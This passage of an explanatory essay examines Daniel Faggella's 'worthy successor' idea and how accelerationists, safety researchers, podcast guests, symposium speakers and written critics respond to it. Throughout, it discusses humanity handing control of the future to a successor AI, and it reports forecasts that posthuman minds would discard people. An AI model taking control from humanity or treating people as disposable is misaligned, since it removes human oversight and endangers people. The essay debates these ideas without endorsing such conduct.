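If he is right anyway, the charts raise a problem for the Preservation column of his matrix. He told Koetsier that these private worlds might need no further technical advance, except perhaps better virtual reality. Even a completely successful permanent ban on strong AI might therefore not preserve human life as people know it.

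## How the idea reached accelerationists and safety researchers, and what they replied

Faggella has argued about succession with AI safety researchers on his podcast and at events he hosts, and some of them have developed milder versions of the idea. His connection with accelerationists is looser. They share some of his themes, but he and e/acc's founder, Guillaume Verdon, don't seem to have debated each other in public.

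### Accelerationists

Verdon launched e/acc in May 2022 under the name Beff Jezos, calling it a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes the response as a mix of approval, criticism and confusion about what e/acc was. In *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, the podcaster Lex Fridman recalls that a Forbes article later revealed that Verdon was behind the account. Faggella writes for much the same community on X, so he and Verdon probably share some readers.

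Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) describes two obvious responses for a humanist who comes to take AI seriously. One is to fight off despair and try to prevent the machines from taking over. The other is to lose faith in humanity and embrace acceleration into a posthuman future. Faggella fits neither, because he wants a posthuman future but thinks the current race towards it is reckless.

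Faggella and Verdon disagree about how humanity's successor should be chosen. If everyone builds as fast as possible, competition determines the successor. Suppose one lab builds a conscious AI and another builds an unconscious one that runs companies slightly more cheaply. The second AI wins the contracts, its owners buy more chips, and after enough rounds no conscious AI is left, even though nobody decided against consciousness. This argument applies Robin Hanson's point about competition to consciousness, the trait Faggella cares about most, and it may be Faggella's best argument against e/acc.

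The argument only works if consciousness puts a system at a disadvantage in a race. Nobody knows whether it does, or whether any sufficiently intelligent system would be conscious anyway. If all such systems are conscious, a race won't eliminate consciousness, and Faggella would need another reason to expect a bad result.

Accelerationists can also reasonably ask Faggella who would enforce his conditions. There is no accepted test for machine consciousness, so a regulator told to admit only worthy successors would have to use some other criterion, and might well choose one that suited the government that appointed it. Supporters of e/acc already suspect that safety rules are a way for a few people to seize control of AI.

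Faggella's answer is potestas, his rule that a restraint should add to total potentia. That gives regulators a goal, but nobody can measure potentia any better than consciousness, so they couldn't tell whether a restraint had worked.

### Safety researchers on the podcast

The Future of Life Institute, which had organized a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, interviewed Faggella in May 2024. The interview gave him an early chance to present his idea to people worried about AI. For about half an hour, he and the interviewer discussed whether to create AGI at all and what a worthy successor is, before moving on to power, open-source AI and business.

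He has since interviewed many of the best-known advocates of caution on The Trajectory, though mostly about other subjects. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, came on in June 2024 to discuss avoiding an arms race, according to a listing for The Trajectory. Over the following winter Faggella interviewed three more for a series on governing AGI:

- Andrea Miotti, in an episode called "A Human-First AI Future"
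- Connor Leahy, in "Slamming the Brakes on the AGI Arms Race"
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, on enhancing human beings as a safer path.

Stuart Russell and Toby Ord later joined the same series. None of these titles mentions a successor. They suggest that Faggella and the safety researchers both disliked the AI race, which people can do without agreeing about what should come after humanity.

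Faggella puts the question to guests directly in his Worthy Successor series, which had reached 34 episodes by late September 2026. Some guests sound close to Faggella. He titled the astronomer Martin Rees's episode "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside" and Richard Sutton's "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". Other guests include Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose work made superintelligence a serious topic, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach. Guests don't necessarily endorse the idea, and two episodes show how much a guest can change it.

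In *Scott Aaronson*, Faggella describes the position of Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, as "AGI That Evolves Our Values Without Replacing Them". On the natural reading, this adds a condition that Faggella's own definition lacks. An AI could develop human values in the way that opposition to slavery spread. People came to apply ideas about fairness that they already had to those they had left out, and an early abolitionist would have recognized the result.

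Faggella hopes for more than this, because he expects a great mind to find kinds of value that people can't imagine. Values that nobody today could recognize would look a lot like replacements for human values. So someone who holds Aaronson's view might reject a successor that Faggella would welcome, however intelligent and joyful it was.

Joe Carlsmith, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), changes the idea more. In The Trajectory's *Joe Carlsmith* (2025), released on 14 November, Carlsmith describes the successor as a whole civilization that has grown wiser, with AI as a set of tools that help people think more clearly and do better philosophy. In the same piece, Faggella calls this framing rare among alignment thinkers. Carlsmith was then a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy but spoke in a personal capacity.

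Carlsmith's approach also doesn't require humanity to hand over control. Faggella's best-known definition of a worthy successor is a mind that people would prefer to have in charge instead of humanity, whereas Carlsmith's civilization could still consist of people. On Faggella's matrix, such a civilization belongs under Progression, not Ascension. Faggella and Carlsmith could still agree on creating a posthuman mind and letting it lead, if a wiser civilization eventually decided to do so. Carlsmith's approach would leave that decision to people better equipped to make it.

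David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, proposed a different test in August 2026, soon after leaving a British government research agency where he had led work on AI with mathematically verifiable safeguards. He told Faggella that a worthy successor needs wisdom, not intelligence, sentience or survival. He defines wisdom as grasping facts about what ought to be, just as knowledge is grasping facts about what is.

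This improves on a test of capability because it would rule out a brilliant and durable AI with bad values. But it assumes that there are facts about what ought to be. If there aren't, the AI has nothing to be wise about, and people would again have to ask whether its values agree with theirs. Davidad also refused to choose between two roles Faggella offered for humanity, "steward of the flame" and "ward of the cosmos", because he didn't think one role could suit everyone.

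In September 2026 the philosopher David Pearce, a guest from outside AI safety, said that a digital mind is a contradiction in terms. He thinks animal nervous systems are special because they bind many separate signals into a single experience. If computers can't do this, a digital successor would fail Faggella's consciousness test however well it behaved, and humanity would have handed the future to something that isn't conscious.

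The biologist Eörs Szathmáry, who helped develop the theory of the major transitions in evolution, argues that the real danger of advanced AI is evolvability, rather than superintelligence or consciousness. Faggella's other requirement for a worthy successor, which he calls autopoiesis, is very similar to evolvability, because he wants a mind that never stops developing. Preventing AI from evolving might be good safety policy, but it would also prevent the successor Faggella has in mind.

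### The two symposia

Faggella hosted an event on the "worthy successor" idea in June 2025 at a $30 million mansion in San Francisco. Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (2025) puts the attendance at about 100. By his own account on LinkedIn, his guests included founders of AI companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion and "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI".

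In *Top AI Researchers Meet to Discuss What Comes After Humanity*, Tangermann reports the reason Faggella gave WIRED for arranging the meeting. Faggella believes people at the big labs know that AGI is likely to end humanity but don't talk about it because their incentives don't allow it. Speakers discussed whether AI could find deeper values that people have never known. They also discussed teaching machines to pursue "the good", worried that people might otherwise enslave something capable of suffering.

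If a machine can suffer, keeping it as a tool may harm it, and anyone arguing for control has to take account of that harm. That wouldn't mean the machine should rule, since people have duties to animals and children without putting them in charge. A lab could also try to avoid building anything that suffers.

Tangermann was unimpressed by the evening and called AGI technology that "isn't even close to existing", pointing to language models that failed at basic tasks. That objection is weaker now. Williams reported in November 2026 that an Anthropic mathematician and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. It was always a weak objection to the moral argument, because how far away AGI is doesn't affect whether the idea is a good one.

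The second symposium, held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, was by invitation only. Vox reported that staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Brad Carson argued there for AI as a tool, telling the audience, "There is an option out there where AI is just a tool for us." Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, now leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards. He has also discussed competition between the United States and China on Faggella's podcast.

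Faggella deserves some credit for letting an opponent speak. Carson's speech is also a reason not to assume that everyone who attended agreed with Faggella. An AI lab employee might have gone out of sympathy with the idea, but might equally have gone out of alarm or to meet investors.

### Critics in writing

David Shapiro, who writes about AI on Substack, used to believe that people were a stepping stone to machine life, and he still finds the arguments for this compelling. He accepts that machines will surpass people in every ability that matters. But he reads Faggella as saying that humanity has a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside, and he thinks this view comes from misanthropy. He thinks Faggella could be right only if humanity were inferior, unworthy and irredeemable.

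Faggella needs to show that a successor could be better than people, but he doesn't need people to be bad. Someone can think a village school is excellent and still want to replace it with a university. Shapiro's stronger objection is to ask why being superior would entitle anything to take over the cosmos. He calls that step a "non sequitur from hell", and the ladder of life doesn't justify it either.

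Shapiro also doubts that replacement will happen, because he thinks people always put their own survival first and so "No AI God will get investors". He expects the profit motive to protect humanity, while Faggella thinks it keeps the labs quiet about where their work is heading.

The profit motive looks like weak protection, though, because investors can fund a successor without wanting one, by paying for a slightly more capable tool every year until machines make most of the decisions. Shapiro raises this possibility himself but doubts it.

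Émile Torres, the philosopher who objects to the label "AI successionism", compares machines built from scratch to displace humanity to "an invasive species let loose on an island". But Torres is just as worried about people who want to become posthuman themselves, naming Sam Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Yudkowsky. Torres argues that the future they want would also end our species, because posthumans would have no reason to keep people who are useless to them and consume valuable resources.

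Faggella isn't one of those examples, but he makes nearly the same forecast, which anyone who thinks lasting coexistence is possible could dispute. Torres sees the forecast as a reason not to create such minds, while Faggella sees it as a reason to make sure they are worth the loss.

A 2026 post on LessWrong criticizes potentia. Its author argues that any single word for what matters fails as a goal to maximize. Complexity, by one mathematical definition, is greatest in random noise, and entropy is greatest in a dispersed cloud of gas. The author accuses Faggella of avoiding this problem by inventing his own word. The post also criticizes his essay on AI girlfriends, which recommends using them as muses who spur men to work harder. The author suggests that we shouldn't trust a theory with the future of the universe if it values love for the work that love produces.

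A commenter replied that the post had misread Faggella. Without claiming to speak for him, the commenter took potentia to mean life becoming more complex in a way that respects individuals, rather than a quantity to maximize. The commenter added that the podcast series is about whether humans must be in charge and what kind of process should shape the future, and that it doesn't assume AIs will replace humans.

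The commenter describes the podcast well, since it allows for Carlsmith's wiser civilization, but makes Faggella's own view sound too gentle. Faggella expects a successor to take back the hardware on which uploaded people live, which hardly respects them as individuals. The criticism of his invented word, "potentia", is only partly fair. Potentia includes the power to reach new kinds of value, so random noise wouldn't have much of it. But this defense works only because the definition already contains the word "value", and Faggella still has to say which new things are valuable.

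The post also says that people may defend their place in the world without proving that they deserve it. Another commenter pointed out that the founders of AI labs could say the same about their companies, and AIs could say it about the galaxy. This is a problem for anyone who answers Faggella by appealing to loyalty to one's own kind, because such loyalty can justify people in resisting a successor but gives the successor no reason to hold back.

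Other safety writers treat successionism as a slogan that needs counter-slogans. In a comment on Jan Kulveit's *The memetics of AI successionism*, an essay about why such ideas spread, a reader suggested several, including "The AI you want isn't the AI you'll get". Faggella makes the same complaint about the AI race.

### Does he want to slow down?

Faggella described his group to WIRED as "an advocacy group for the slowing down of AI progress, if anything", so that progress goes in the right direction. This counts against treating him as another accelerationist, but it doesn't refute Shapiro, since someone can believe that humanity should step aside one day and still want that to happen slowly. Futurism lists Faggella among people who are "more forward about their pro-AI position", which is true of his hopes but misleading about the policies he wants now.

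The words "if anything" make the commitment tentative, and the remark doesn't specify a treaty, a limit on computing power or a length of time. Still, it fits his opposition to the arms race and his wish for countries to coordinate.

Safety researchers who want a slowdown mostly want time to keep AI under human control or to make sure it doesn't kill people. Faggella wants time to make sure that whatever replaces people is conscious and keeps growing. People with either aim could vote the same way on a treaty this year. They would disagree if a lab ever produced a machine that met Faggella's conditions, because he would want to let it lead and a supporter of Miotti's "human-first" future would not.

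Faggella and safety researchers might disagree much sooner over how long to wait, because he worries that the West may not have even 25 years. A researcher who wanted 50 years to make AI safe could expect his support for less than half that time.
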